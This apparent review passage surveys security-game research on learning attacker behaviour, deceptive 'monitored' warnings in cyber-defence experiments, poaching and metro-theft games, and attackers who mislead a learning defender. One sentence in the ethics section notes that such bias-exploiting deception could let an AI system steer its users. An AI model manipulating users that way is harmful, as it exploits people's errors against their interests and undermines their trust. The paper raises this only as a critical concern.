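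Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, derived conditions under which a policy optimized against a learned model comes close to the true optimum. As well as the model having low average prediction error, the data must include policies close to the true optimum and policies close to the one the model recommends. Otherwise a model that is accurate for the patrols the defender has already used can be wrong about the patrol it recommends. They therefore advise collecting data on attacks against many different policies instead of many attacks against a few.

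The two-target game is an extreme case. Suppose a defender has always covered A with probability 0.6 and attackers are quantal responders. Attacks split evenly between the targets whatever λ is, so every value of λ fits the data equally well. After a thousand attacks, the defender can predict the split accurately but cannot tell whether the right probability of covering A is 0.67, as it would be if λ is 5, or 0.76, as it would be if λ is 1.

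Even when the data are varied, errors matter more at some targets than at others. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and three targets that the defender values equally. The attacker values them at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and gets nothing if caught. The best policy covers each of the first two targets half the time and leaves the third unguarded. A defender who estimates the attacker's values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0 arrives at the same policy despite these errors.

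Now halve every error and reverse its direction, so that the estimates are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3. The defender moves about a quarter of the guard's time to the third target, which the attacker doesn't want. Coverage of the first two falls to about 37%, and the chance that an attack succeeds rises from 50% to 63%. The more accurate estimate produces the worse patrol. (The example assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. Under the best policy, the unguarded third target is worth as much to the attacker as the other two.)

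Perrault and colleagues therefore trained the model to increase the defender's payoff from the resulting patrol, instead of training it to predict attacks and optimizing the patrol afterwards. On the choices that Nguyen and colleagues had collected, the model's predictions were 2% to 20% worse by a standard measure, but the resulting policies earned the defender more. The gain was significant with 24 targets and borderline significant with 8. In simulations, the model's errors were smaller at the targets that mattered most to the defender and larger elsewhere.

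However, no one played against these policies. Perrault and colleagues used a version of SUQR fitted to the test games to estimate how people would have responded. In making the comparison, they therefore assumed that SUQR describes how people react to a change in coverage, which is the part of the prediction that Sinha and colleagues warn about.

### Quantal response as insurance

A defender can also use a behavioural model without trusting its predictions. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) examines quantal response as protection for a defender who has misjudged the attacker. The defender places a decoy at random in a computer network, and an attacker who strikes the decoy is caught. There are four games, which combine two networks, of 8 and 16 machines with real software flaws, with two versions of a standard severity score used to set the values. All the attackers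 are simulated.

Rahman and colleagues computed quantal policies for six assumed values of λ from 0.5 to 50 and tested each against attackers whose true λ took six values. The quantal policy did better than the equilibrium in all 144 combinations, even when the assumed λ was a hundred times too high or too low.

The reason is that the equilibrium leaves several targets tied. In the main game, it made five machines equally attractive to attackers and predicted a payoff of −76.92, assuming attackers would choose the one that hurt the defender least. Quantal attackers spread across all five, and the defender got about −77.45. The quantal policy allowed for that spread and covered almost the same machines in slightly different proportions. Its advantage over the equilibrium was between 0.03 and 0.49 points. In a game where nine tied machines differed far more in value to the defender, the equilibrium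 fell about 17 points short of its prediction.

The paper's headline gains of 46% to 175% come from 25 variants of the game, each with its own payoff scale. Like the 350% gain credited to PROTECT, these percentages depend on where zero falls on the scale, so the margins in points are a better guide.

Rahman and colleagues also tested the policy for a λ of 2 against 18 simulated attackers who did not follow quantal response. It beat the equilibrium against 12 of them, including one who always chose whichever nearly optimal target was worst for the defender, and roughly tied with it against 2. The policy is meant to guard against noisy attackers, and it lost by 0.12 to 0.24 points against the other 4, who were not noisy and concentrated their attacks on a single favourite target.

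Beating the equilibrium is a weak test, though. In the two-target game, any coverage of A above 0.6 does better than the equilibrium against quantal responders, whatever their λ. MATCH, which the simulations did not include, would also beat the equilibrium. The defender also knew the attacker's exact payoffs, as in the laboratory experiments, so the simulations did not test protection against errors in those payoffs.

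Within those limits, the exact value of λ hardly mattered. Rahman and colleagues computed one policy with the best average over all six values, much as PROTECT's designers had done for Boston, and another optimized for the worst of the six. Both came within about a tenth of a point of the policy computed with a λ of 2.

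## Experiments with deceptive warnings

The policies compared so far differ only in where the defender sends guards. Unlike the attacker, the defender also knows where the guards are today, and can choose to reveal some of this. Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues worked out how in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (2015). In the first stage of their game, the defender commits to coverage probabilities and the attacker picks a target. In the second, the defender either warns the attacker that the target is guarded or stays silent, and the attacker then attacks or walks away. If the attacker walks away, both sides get zero. Some of the warnings are false, and the attacker knows how often.

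In one version of their example, nine air marshals protect 20 equally valuable flights. If the attacker targets an unguarded flight, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 2. If the flight is guarded, the attacker loses 1 and the defender gains 1. Each flight has a marshal 45% of the time, so an attack is worth 0.1 to the attacker and −0.65 to the defender. Suppose the captain announces a marshal whenever there is one on board, and also on nine of every 11 flights without one. The announcement is made on 90% of flights and is true half the time, so attacking after hearing it is worth nothing to the attacker. If the attacker then chooses not to attack, the defender loses only on the 10% of flights with no announcement, and the defender's expected result improves from −0.65 to −0.2.

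### How often to bluff

Suppose that a guard is at the target with probability m, that a successful attacker gains R, and that an attacker who meets the guard loses P. The defender always warns when the guard is there, and warns with probability f when the guard is elsewhere. An attack after a warning is then worth

[(1 − m) × f × R − m × P] / [m + (1 − m) × f]

to the attacker. The bottom line is the overall chance of a warning. The top line is zero when

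f = (m × P) / ((1 − m) × R)

If the defender bluffs more often than this, attacking after a warning becomes profitable. Bluffing less often leaves more unguarded targets without a warning, and the attacker can hit those safely.

One computer in the experiment described below had a reward of 8 and a penalty of 5, and an analyst monitored it 51% of the time. The formula gives f = (0.51 × 5) / (0.49 × 8), or about 65%. Out of 100 visits, the attacker would see a true warning 51 times, a false warning 32 times and no warning 17 times. About 38% of the warnings are false, so the expected reward from attacking after a warning (38% of 8) equals the expected penalty (62% of 5), apart from rounding.

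An attacker who obeys the warnings collects 8 points on 17% of visits, for an average of about 1.37. An attacker who ignores them and always attacks also averages 1.37, because the extra attacks are worth zero on average. Xu and colleagues prove that optimal warnings always leave a rational attacker exactly as well off as without warnings. Attackers therefore lose nothing by ignoring them, and the defender is again relying on attackers to break the tie in the defender's favour.

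Warnings help only where an attack after a warning would hurt the defender. Suppose that in the two-target game with coverage of 0.6 at A, the attacker can walk away, leaving both sides with a payoff of zero. The defender would lose 0.83 on average from an attack after a warning at A, so deterring it raises the defender's result against an attacker who goes to A from −3.4 to −2.8. At B, the guard would be present after three warnings in four, so the defender would gain 0.25 on average from an attack. Warnings there would therefore turn away attackers the defender would rather catch, lowering the result from −0.8 to −0.93. In a zero-sum game, warnings can't help at all, because an attack worth nothing to the attacker does the defender no harm.

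Xu and colleagues assume that the defender keeps to the announced rate of bluffing, since attackers would otherwise ignore the warnings. They also assume that attackers can't see for themselves whether a guard is there.

### The Insider Attack Game

In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) tested the scheme on 290 online players. In their Insider Attack Game, the player is an employee trying to steal data from six company computers, and two security analysts each monitor one. The screen shows each computer's reward, its penalty and how often an analyst monitors it. After the player picks a computer, a message may say that it is being monitored, and the player then continues or withdraws. Players did five practice trials and four rounds of 25 trials, with six new computers in each round. They earned $1 plus a bonus of two cents a point, with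 the bonus capped at $4.50.

One group never saw a warning. A second saw warnings at the rates the formula gives. A third saw the same warnings, along with the percentage of warnings on that computer that were false.

| Condition | Players | Predicted share of trials with an attack | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 100% | 98.4% |
| Warnings | 98 | 33% | 79.4% |
| Warnings with the false-warning rate shown | 96 | 33% | 81.1% |

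The prediction of 33% assumes that players attack only when they get no warning, which happened about a third of the time. But they also attacked after roughly 72% of warnings. This rate was almost the same for true and false warnings, so players could not tell which warnings were false. The false-warning rate did not help the players who saw it. Nearly half of the players who got warnings attacked on more than 95% of trials.

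Warnings still worked better than no warnings. Players who got them attacked about 80% of the unmonitored computers they picked, which was more than the 50% theory had predicted but less than in the group without warnings, where players attacked nearly all of them. Bluffing probably also led to fewer successful attacks than honest warnings would have. If every warning were true and players obeyed them all, they would attack in only 67% of trials, but every attack would succeed. With bluffs, players attacked more often, but only about 53% of trials ended in a successful attack.

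The players' total points did not differ between the conditions, as expected, because attacking after a warning was worth about zero points on average, the same as not attacking. Cranford and colleagues set the value of attacking slightly below zero to break the tie, but the difference was so small that players had little reason to obey the warning. The high attack rate is therefore weaker evidence of irrationality than it seems.

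### Learning from bluffs

Cranford and colleagues explain the attacks with instance-based learning, a theory that people decide by recalling what happened in similar situations. Each memory, or instance, holds the situation, the choice and the outcome. To judge an attack, the player averages the outcomes of past attacks, giving more weight to recent, frequent and similar ones. The player attacks if the average is above zero. In the computer model, a memory four times as old has half the weight, other things being equal, and random noise affects recall.

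Suppose a player remembers attacking twice after warnings. The recent attack gained 8, and the other, four times as long ago, lost 5. The weights are 1 and 0.5, so the expected outcome is (8 − 2.5) / 1.5, or about 3.7, and the player attacks. If the order were reversed, the expected outcome would be about −0.7, and the player would withdraw. A player who has just called a bluff successfully is therefore likely to ignore the next warning.

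Losses after warnings were about as common as gains, so recent luck alone does not explain why players attacked so often. The model also stores the player's expectation as if it were another outcome. If the player who expected 3.7 then loses 5, the two new memories average about −0.65, so most of the loss's effect disappears. Cranford and colleagues call this confirmation bias. A version of the model that stored only real outcomes attacked about half the time, far less than people did. The same mechanism can keep cautious players from attacking, since someone who withdraws gets zero and never finds out whether the warning was a bluff.

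Across 1,000 simulated games with warnings, the model's attack rate on each trial was typically within about four percentage points of the players'. The researchers had revised the model after seeing how people played, which makes this match weaker evidence that it can predict behavior. For instance, people attacked all the computers at similar rates after a warning, so the researchers removed the computer's reward and penalty from that stage of the model's decision. The later experiments are a harder test because the model had to predict how people would respond to new kinds of warning.

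### Fewer warnings

In *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone* (2019), Cooney, Wang and colleagues tried to improve the scheme by changing how often the defender bluffs. They fitted a model of how players responded to different rates of false warnings and optimized against it. The resulting policy did significantly worse than the original. Because players were almost certain to attack a computer without a warning, the policy sent more warnings, and players stopped paying attention to them.

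They then tried sending fewer warnings without changing the share that were false. This requires the defender to stay silent about some of the analysts who are present. *Warning Time* (Cooney, Vayanos and colleagues, 2019) calls this two-way deception, since both a warning and a silence can mislead. In the original one-way scheme, silence always meant that no one was watching. The table shows what happens at the computer with a reward of 8 and a penalty of 5 when the defender sends three-quarters as many warnings.

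| Visits out of 100 | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, monitored | 51 | 38 |
| Warning, unmonitored | 32 | 24 |
| Silence, monitored | 0 | 13 |
| Silence, unmonitored | 17 | 25 |

Cutting warnings by a quarter at every computer hurts the defender against a perfectly rational attacker. Attacking when no warning appears is still worth about 3.6 points, so such an attacker does it every time and succeeds on 25 visits instead of 17. But when the attackers were people, the cut gave the defender a significantly better result over the whole game than the original scheme did, although it did worse in the last round.

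Two further versions set the frequency separately for each computer, one using a decision tree and the other a neural network, both trained on 17,786 decisions that players had made after warnings. Both versions beat the original scheme overall, and the neural network version beat it in every round. The neural network version generally sent more warnings at computers that few players wanted and fewer at the tempting ones.

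The models were not good at predicting individual choices. In the first round, the neural network's accuracy of 78% was no better than guessing "attack" every time. It could still improve the policy because the optimization needed only a rough estimate of how the chance of an attack changes with the frequency of warnings. The training data also came from three schemes with different warning frequencies, which fits Sinha and colleagues' advice to learn from varied policies. But the training data and the test used the same computers in the same order, so the experiment does not show that the learned frequencies would work elsewhere.

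The added uncertainty about what the absence of a warning meant had almost no effect. Under every scheme, players who saw no warning attacked more than 96% of the time. The benefit came from players obeying more of the warnings they did see, and the defender had to weigh that benefit against the extra attacks on computers that showed no warning.

### Warnings fitted to the player

A fixed scheme treats a player who obeys every warning the same as one who obeys none. In *Adaptive Cyber Deception* (2020), Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues tried to restore each player's belief in warnings when it wore off. Every ten trials, their software estimated how likely the player was to attack after a warning, based on the player's past choices and how recent they were. The next ten trials had only true warnings if renewed belief was expected to prevent more attacks later than the lack of bluffs would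 add during those trials.

The 99 people who played against this scheme attacked somewhat less than those who played against the original. The defender's score, which counts attacks on unmonitored computers, improved only marginally. While the software was rebuilding players' belief in its warnings, they could see that every unmonitored computer was safe to attack.

The model had predicted a larger improvement. It closely matched only the 56% of players who attacked less than 95% of the time. The other 44% kept attacking even when almost all the warnings they saw were true. Under the original scheme, players did no worse by ignoring warnings, but when every warning in a block is true, attacking after one always loses. These players were evidently not using the warnings, and about 23% of them said so in a survey afterwards. Cranford and colleagues suggest moving more analysts to the computers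 these players prefer, because a change in coverage affects even people who don't read the warnings.

A more ambitious scheme runs a copy of the memory model alongside each player. *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method from tutoring software that tracks where a student goes wrong. After every trial, the program replaces the model's own choice and outcome with the player's. If the model predicted a gain but the player withdrew, the program also changes that prediction to a loss. On existing data from 100 players, the model predicted the next choice correctly 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the round. Always guessing "attack" would have been right about 79% of the time.

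When no analyst is monitoring a computer, the scheme uses these predictions to show whichever message makes this player less likely to attack. When an analyst is present, it shows whichever message makes an attack more likely, so that the player is caught and becomes more cautious.

In simulations, the scheme reduced attacks by an average of only 2.7% compared with people's behaviour under the original scheme, although it also shifted attacks towards monitored computers. Cranford and colleagues did not test it on people in that study. They acknowledged that it did not substantially improve on other two-way schemes that treat everyone alike. Good predictions of a person's next choice helped little here because the defender could change only a message, and many players ignored messages.

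### When players miss a warning

Outside a laboratory, people overlook warnings or think they have seen one when they haven't. Cranford, Ou and colleagues studied this in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity* (2023). Their scheme, confusion signaling, adjusts how often the defender bluffs so that attacking after noticing a warning still has an expected value of zero. If players miss 30% of warnings and imagine one 10% of the time when none is given, the defender should bluff on about 59% of unmonitored visits to the example computer, down from 65%.

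To imitate these errors, the researchers removed 30% of the planned warnings and added warnings to 10% of the planned silences. The 101 players were therefore sometimes caught at a computer that had shown no warning, even though the instructions said this could not happen. The players kept attacking at a high rate after silence and attacked less often after warnings, although the researchers had expected them to become warier of silence.

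Cranford and colleagues suggest that players find an unexpected loss memorable and recall it as a warning they must have missed. They added this to the model after the experiment, and the revised model fits the results well, but no experiment has yet tested the explanation separately. When some silences were misleading, Cooney's players had also obeyed more warnings while continuing to attack after silence, so the pattern itself is probably real.

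The experiment provides less evidence about whether the correction works. Cranford and colleagues compared it with the original scheme played without any missed or imagined warnings, so the two conditions differed in both the correction and the errors. Players attacked less often overall under the corrected scheme, but the defender's score in the last two rounds was about the same under both. For the first two rounds, they report "lower defender expected utility", a phrase they apply to losses as well as gains, so it is unclear which scheme did better.

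### Professional attackers

Players in these games made 100 attempts and learned the result of each attack immediately. An employee caught stealing data would rarely get a second attempt, so they would have little chance to learn that some warnings are bluffs. Cranford and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may make few attempts, and reply that the model could describe a group of attackers instead. That works only if the attackers share what they learn. A single attacker with no experience of the warnings might obey them more often than the players did.

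There is some evidence that professionals have similar biases. *Exploratory Analysis of Decision-Making Biases of Professional Red Teamers* examined data from a two-day exercise in which professionals attacked a realistic network. It found signs of confirmation bias and framing effects, in which the description of a situation changes what people do. The analysis was exploratory and did not test warnings like those in the Insider Attack Game.

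Fitting a defence to an attacker's personality looks harder. *Risk Psychology and Cyber Attack Tactics* (2025) used measures of individual traits to predict which techniques attackers would choose. In its preliminary results, the traits were weak predictors overall, though they may matter more in combination with how the situation is framed. Tracking what a person does has worked better in the Insider Attack Game, but the defender must be able to recognize the same person across attempts, which Cranford and colleagues note is often impossible on a real network.

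### Exploiting the attacker's biases

The paper on personalized warnings states that the aim is to predict a person's choices and "exploit their biases". Researchers in the wider programme call this oppositional human factors. *Mental Firewall Breached* (2024) describes it as the inverse of ordinary design research, since designers use what they know about human performance to impair it. The objection is that such a defence relies on a person's mistakes instead of giving them reasons, and works best on the people who are easiest to mislead.

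In *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, Cranford and colleagues defend deception that prevents harm, comparing it to a lawn sign for an alarm that doesn't exist. The person the sign deceives is trying to commit a crime and can avoid the deception by stopping. This is a good defence of the original scheme, which works on an attacker who knows exactly how often the warnings are false. The defender could therefore publish the rate, and a rational attacker ends up no worse off than without warnings.

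Deception is harder to justify in the personalized scheme, which depends on the person's errors and sometimes encourages an attack in order to punish it. In the simulations, attackers gained less from unmonitored computers and lost more at monitored ones. A thief may have no right to complain about that, but the defender first has to know that the person is a thief. Every player in the game is an attacker by design, whereas a company's software would have to track employees before any of them had done anything wrong. If it couldn't follow individuals, it would fit the deception to a group that might include innocent people.

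Cooney and colleagues use the word "attack" for any unwanted behaviour, including speeding, and propose similar warnings for commuters and fare evaders. The method does not require the person to be doing anything wrong, so a company could use it to steer customers, or an AI system to steer its users.

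## Repeated play with people who learn or mislead

A defender who sees attacks every week can keep refitting its model of the attackers and changing patrols to match. But attackers also learn, and some may realize that their choices today affect where the patrols will be next month.

In *A Game of Thrones* (2015), Kar, Fang and colleagues studied repeated play with an online game run over several weeks. Each player acted as a poacher placing a snare for a hippopotamus in a park of 25 cells, nine of which had a ranger at any time. Players could see every cell's coverage probability, reward and penalty. Rewards rose with the number of animals in a cell and fell with distance from the player's starting point. The same players, about 38 in each group, returned for five rounds and earned $7.60 on average.

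The researchers had no data before the first round, so they used the maximin policy. Before each later round, they refitted a model to the choices so far and switched to the policy it produced. Each model had its own group of players, so no player had learned from patrols based on another model.

### Heavy losses in the second round

The existing models did badly as soon as the researchers relied on them. In one park, a policy based on SUQR, the weighted-sum model from the single-game experiments, scored −5.26 in the second round, while maximin scored −0.18. The other existing models also did significantly worse than maximin in that round, including one designed for the worst type of attacker seen so far. SUQR later improved, but in one park its total score didn't overtake maximin's until the fifth and final round. None of the other existing models caught up. The worst was a version of SUQR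 that fits separate weights to each attack. PAWS, a patrol planner for wildlife parks, was originally based on that version.

Kar and colleagues point out that a round in a real park can last for months, and a park may not recover the animals it loses while the model improves. Rangers may also stop trusting the software.

They blame the losses on a lack of variety in the data. Under the first policy, players saw only a few levels of coverage, so the model had to extrapolate their responses to the rest. Ford and colleagues found the same problem on road networks, where the training data also came from a maximin policy.

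Such data can produce misleading weights. In one park, the basic SUQR model gave coverage a weight of +2.9 and reward a weight of −0.2. These weights imply that players were attracted to rangers and slightly deterred by rewards, but players actually avoided the most heavily guarded cells. The error probably arose in part because maximin puts more rangers where there are more animals, which makes it hard to tell which of the two attracted players. Kar and colleagues proved that when the coverage weight is positive, the defender's best policy is a pure strategy, which leaves the same cells unguarded every day.

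### Returning after a success

Kar and colleagues proposed a model, SHARP, that accounts for whether past attacks succeeded. On average, 75% of players who had succeeded chose a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52% of those who had failed. Similarity depends on a cell's coverage, animals, penalty and distance.

SHARP scores each kind of cell by subtracting failed attacks from successful ones and dividing by all attacks, then averages this over the rounds. A cell where every attack succeeded scores 1, and the model then gives more weight to that cell's animals and less to its rangers and distance. In one example, a cell has two animals and 25% coverage, and every attack on it in the first round succeeded. SHARP raises the cell's predicted appeal from −0.29 to 0.855, so it predicts about three times as many attacks there relative to other cells. If players have not yet seen a kind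 of cell, SHARP estimates its score from the five most similar kinds they have seen.

The adjustment starts small and grows each round, because early data provide little information about most kinds of cell. A version that applied the full adjustment from the start did better than SUQR but worse than SHARP. However, the rate of growth depends on knowing that the game has five rounds, and patrolling a park has no final round.

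SHARP did significantly better than every alternative throughout the experiment, but its margin over maximin was small at first. In the park where SUQR scored −5.26 in the second round, SHARP scored −0.10 and maximin scored −0.18. Early on, SHARP helped mainly by avoiding the bad policies that the other models produced.

The difference between 75% and 52% may overstate how much people learn from success. Someone who always prefers lightly guarded cells will succeed often and keep choosing similar cells, even if past results have no influence on them. Players also saw the new coverage probabilities before every round, so they could learn nothing about their current chances from an earlier success. A real poacher does not see these probabilities, and a success is some evidence that rangers seldom visit the area. Experience could matter more in a park than in the game.

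### Thieves in a metro

Some criminals look for opportunities as they move around instead of planning an attack in advance. Abbasi, Short and colleagues studied this behaviour in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (2015), using a treasure hunt on a metro map with six stations. Two officers patrolled three stations each. Players travelled between stations to collect stars and got nothing if an officer was there. They knew how much time the officers spent at each station, but not where the officers were at a given moment. The data came from 167 players, who each played four games.

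The best model of their choices combined SUQR with a curve that converts the actual coverage probability into the probability people act on. This curve had the opposite shape to the one in prospect theory. With the fitted parameters of one of the two leading models, a 5% chance of meeting an officer counted as about 3%, and a 50% chance as about 77%. With prospect theory's standard parameters, those chances count as about 12% and 43%. Kar and colleagues found a curve of the same general shape as the fitted one among their poachers.

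Prospect theory implies that a few guards spread thinly over many targets deter more people than they would if people weighed the odds accurately, whereas the metro curve implies that light coverage deters hardly anyone, so the defender should concentrate guards until people notice them. The evidence for the curve is mixed. Including it clearly improved the score on a standard measure that penalizes extra parameters, but the best model's errors on new data were not significantly smaller than those of SUQR without the curve.

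Abbasi and colleagues also report that players cared more about gains than losses, again the reverse of what prospect theory predicts. But a "loss" in their analysis meant moving to a station with fewer stars than the last one. Players never lost stars they had collected, so this is a weak test of how people feel about losses.

### Different kinds of player

*Adversaries Wising Up*, a follow-up by Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues (2016), had usable data from 191 players, each given at least 50 turns. The researchers grouped the players by how often they switched stations. Players who switched on at most 10% of turns usually chose the best station available. Those who switched on at least 70% of turns chose, on average, the third best. The rest fell in between. An earlier study had found the same three groups, but the number of turns in that study had varied by chance.

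Players who moved more often tended to choose stations with a lower average value (correlation −0.9). Part of this comes from the rules, since travelling takes time and the researchers divided each station's expected reward by the time needed to reach it. Moving often had a much weaker correlation with the final score (−0.36).

Fitting one model to all players hid large differences between them. Quantal response gave a λ of 0.41 for all players together, but 1.28 for those who rarely moved and 0.07 for those who moved constantly. Players also improved over the 50 turns, as more of them settled at one station and a growing share of attacks went to the best station. A defender who had fitted λ to the first ten turns would have overestimated how many mistakes players made later.

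### Pretending to want something else

In all these experiments, the researchers treated each choice as honest evidence of what the player wanted. But an attacker who knows that the defender is learning may choose a worse target now so that the defender later switches to a patrol that suits the attacker better.

Suppose the defender in the two-target game doesn't know the attacker's payoffs. The defender raises coverage of A until attacks move to B, then chooses the best policy given that switching point. An honest attacker switches when coverage of A reaches 0.6, and then gets 1.4 from attacking B.

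A dishonest attacker values an unguarded A at 5 and an unguarded B at 3, but imitates someone who values them at 10 and 2 by striking A until the defender guards it 79% of the time. The defender concludes that A needs more protection and guards B only 21% of the time. The attacker then strikes B, as planned, for an expected payoff of 2.14.

Pretending loses the attacker points at first. If the defender tests coverage of 0.7, an honest attacker strikes B for 1.8 points, but the impostor has to strike A for only 0.8. Over ten such attacks, the impostor gives up 10 points. Each later attack gains 0.74 points more than honest behaviour would have, so the impostor recovers the loss after 14 of them.

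Claiming an even stronger interest in A would backfire. If the attacker seemed willing to strike A at coverage of up to 0.9, the defender would choose 0.9 and welcome an attack there, because the defender would lose only 0.1 on average. To maintain the pretense, the attacker would have to strike A, where most of the guards would be.

An attacker can also pretend to have little interest in A. If they switch to B once coverage of A reaches 0.3, the defender will settle on 0.3, expecting to gain 0.10 from attacks on B. The attacker then strikes A instead.

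| Attacker's behaviour | Coverage of A | Final attack | Attacker's result | Defender's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | B | 1.40 | −0.80 |
| Exaggerates interest in A | 0.79 | B | 2.14 | −1.36 |
| Hides interest in A, then strikes it | 0.30 | A | 3.20 | −6.70 |

The betrayal does the most damage, but each practice attack on B at coverage of 0.3 earns only 0.2, compared with 1.4 for an honest attack. If every attack has the same stakes, the plan earns more in total than honest play with one practice attack, but not with two. It suits an attacker for whom one attack matters far more than the rest.

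### How much a lie can gain

Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, worked out the best lie for an attacker who picks one false set of payoffs and always acts on it. They assume that guards can cover any combination of targets. Whatever the attacker really wants, the best lie makes the defender play maximin, as in the second row of the table. In most cases, the attacker can do this by pretending to want exactly what hurts the defender most. In a zero-sum game the attacker already wants that, so lying gains nothing.

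In their example, one guard protects three targets. If the attacker is honest, the defender covers each target with probability 1/3, the attacker strikes target 3, and each side gets a payoff of 1/3. The attacker's best lie leads the defender to cover the targets with probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The attacker then strikes target 3, which is unguarded, and gets 1, while the defender gets 0.

A defender can start with maximin, as Kar and colleagues did, because it needs no data about the attacker. A defender who then learns from a perfect liar ends up playing maximin again and still gets the maximin payoff, which limits the damage. This limit does not protect the defender if the attacker stops acting on the false payoffs, as in the table's last row. In *The Art of Manipulation*, Nguyen and Sinha (2022) examine a more flexible liar, who plans a sequence of misleading attacks against a defender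 who keeps relearning.

Nguyen and Xu also simulated attackers who could misstate each payoff only within a narrow range, or could lie about only some targets. On average, the attackers still gained from lying and the defender still lost, and both effects grew as these limits loosened.

Outside security games, the follower can sometimes gain much more. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) proved that a follower can make the leader learn essentially any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. They also showed that finding the best lie, or one very close to it, takes little computation. In one example, an honest follower gets only the value of its safe option, a small amount α. By pretending that this option is worth 1, the follower forces the leader to make a much better offer and gets 1, which is a hundred times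 its honest payoff if α is 0.01.

Nguyen and Xu give another example, in which two people want to spend the evening together. The leader prefers the opera and the follower prefers basketball. If the follower is honest, the leader commits to the opera, and the follower goes along and gets a payoff of 1. If the follower pretends to prefer basketball even when going alone, the leader chooses basketball and the follower gets 2. Nguyen and Xu observe that the lie works as a commitment. The leader announces a policy first, but the follower has the advantage of moving first because they have already fixed the behaviour that the leader will learn from.

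### Making lies unprofitable

The proposed defence is for the leader to commit in advance to a rule that assigns a policy to each type of follower they might appear to face. The leader can then remove the reward for lying by assigning some types a policy other than the one that would be best if the follower were behaving honestly.

In the two-target game, suppose the attacker is either the original type or a second type who values A at 10 and B at 2. The defender would normally cover A with probability 0.79 against the second type. If the defender lowers this to 0.78, the second type strictly prefers to strike A. An original-type attacker imitating the second type would then have to strike A too and would get only 0.32, compared with 1.4 for being honest. The lower coverage reduces the defender's payoff by only 0.06 when the attacker really is the second type.

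The defender loses more by guarding against lies when it has to allow for more possible types. An impostor could instead imitate someone who switches to B when coverage of A reaches 0.75. To make that type strike A, the defender would have to keep coverage just below 0.75 and accept a payoff of about −1.75 instead of −1.25. If many attackers really are of that type, the defender may do better by tolerating some lying.

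*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) examines such rules when the follower can imitate any type on a known list. It finds that they can reduce the leader's losses, but that finding the best one is computationally hard in general. The problem is easier in security games, for which *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives a fast method for finding the best rule. The paper also gives an approximate method for a defender who has no idea what payoffs the attacker might have. In its tests, the defender did significantly better with these methods than by ignoring manipulation.

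Like the patrols, these rules depend on the defender's commitment. Once the defender thinks it knows the attacker's type, it will be tempted to use the best policy against that type, and an attacker who expects this has a reason to lie again. The attacker must also understand the rule, which is much harder to observe than a patrol.

### What mistakes reveal

The deceptive attacker discussed so far optimizes perfectly, and such an attacker reveals little even when honest. If the attacker strikes B at coverage of 0.7, the defender learns that B is the better target, but not by how much. To find out, the defender has to keep changing the policy until the attacker switches targets. In games with many actions, this can take an impractical number of trials.

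Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, proved that a follower who makes mistakes can be much easier to learn from. Under quantal response, how often people choose each option depends on how much they value it:

ln(q(A) / q(B)) = λ × (U(A) − U(B))

where ln is the natural logarithm, q is the share of attacks on each target, and U is the target's expected value to the attacker. At coverage of 0.7 with λ at 1, about 27% of attacks fall on A. The logarithm of 27/73 is about −1, so A must be worth one point less than B. After a hundred attacks, the defender would usually know the difference to within half a point, without having changed the policy.

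Wu and colleagues show that if the leader could see exactly how often the follower chose each action, it could work out all the differences in the follower's payoffs by trying as many well-chosen policies as it has actions. That number doesn't depend on how many actions the follower has. A leader that sees only individual choices must observe more of them when the game is larger, when it needs more precision, or when the follower's least likely choice is rarer.

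The main obstacle to learning is that the follower makes some choices only rarely. In Wu and colleagues' basic method, the defender observes responses to pure strategies, such as keeping the guard at one target every night. If the guard is always at B and λ is 1, only about one attack in 400 falls on B, so the defender would wait a long time to learn from those mistakes. They become even rarer as λ rises. Wu and colleagues therefore add a version that switches to a mixed policy when nearly all the responses are the same. This helps, but less and less as the follower approaches perfect rationality.

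The method needs a known λ, because choices reveal only λ multiplied by the difference in value. It also assumes that people respond to expected value, which the laboratory experiments give good reason to doubt. If players avoid guards more than expected value would predict, the method will underestimate how much they value the guarded targets. Wu and colleagues tested it only on simulated followers, with ten million choices per game in one set of tests.

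Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, train a neural network to predict the defender's payoff directly from the patrol policy, without choosing a model of attacker behaviour. But they trained it on 5,000 examples per game, most with a different random policy and all with simulated attackers. A police force could not try thousands of random policies to collect such data.

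Noise doesn't protect the defender from deception either. An attacker who makes many choices can fake how often they choose each target, as well as which target they prefer. Wu and colleagues' proof assumes the choices reflect the follower's real payoffs.

### Do people deceive a learning defender?

None of these deception studies tested whether people would deceive the leader. The results come from proofs and simulations in which the follower calculates the best lie. To do that, the follower has to know the leader's payoffs, understand how the leader learns, and expect to play long enough to recover the early losses.

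The experiments with people mostly point to behaviour simpler than deception. Players in Kar's poaching experiments tended to return to what had worked, and the metro players moved towards stations that offered higher immediate rewards. Neither pattern suggests that people gave up rewards to mislead the defender. But the experiments were not designed to detect deception, and they gave players little reason to try it. Kar and colleagues fitted each model to a whole group's choices, so a player who chose a bad cell to distort the model would have borne the full loss, changed the next patrol only slightly, and shared any benefit with everyone else.

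The same reasoning applies to poachers or fare evaders who act separately. Deception is more plausible when most of the attacks come from one organization, such as a smuggling ring, which can sacrifice small shipments to protect a large one. An experiment could test this by having one player face a learning defender for many rounds and telling the player how the defender learns. If players then gave up early gains as the theory predicts, that would be direct evidence of deception.

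## Field trials with counted outcomes

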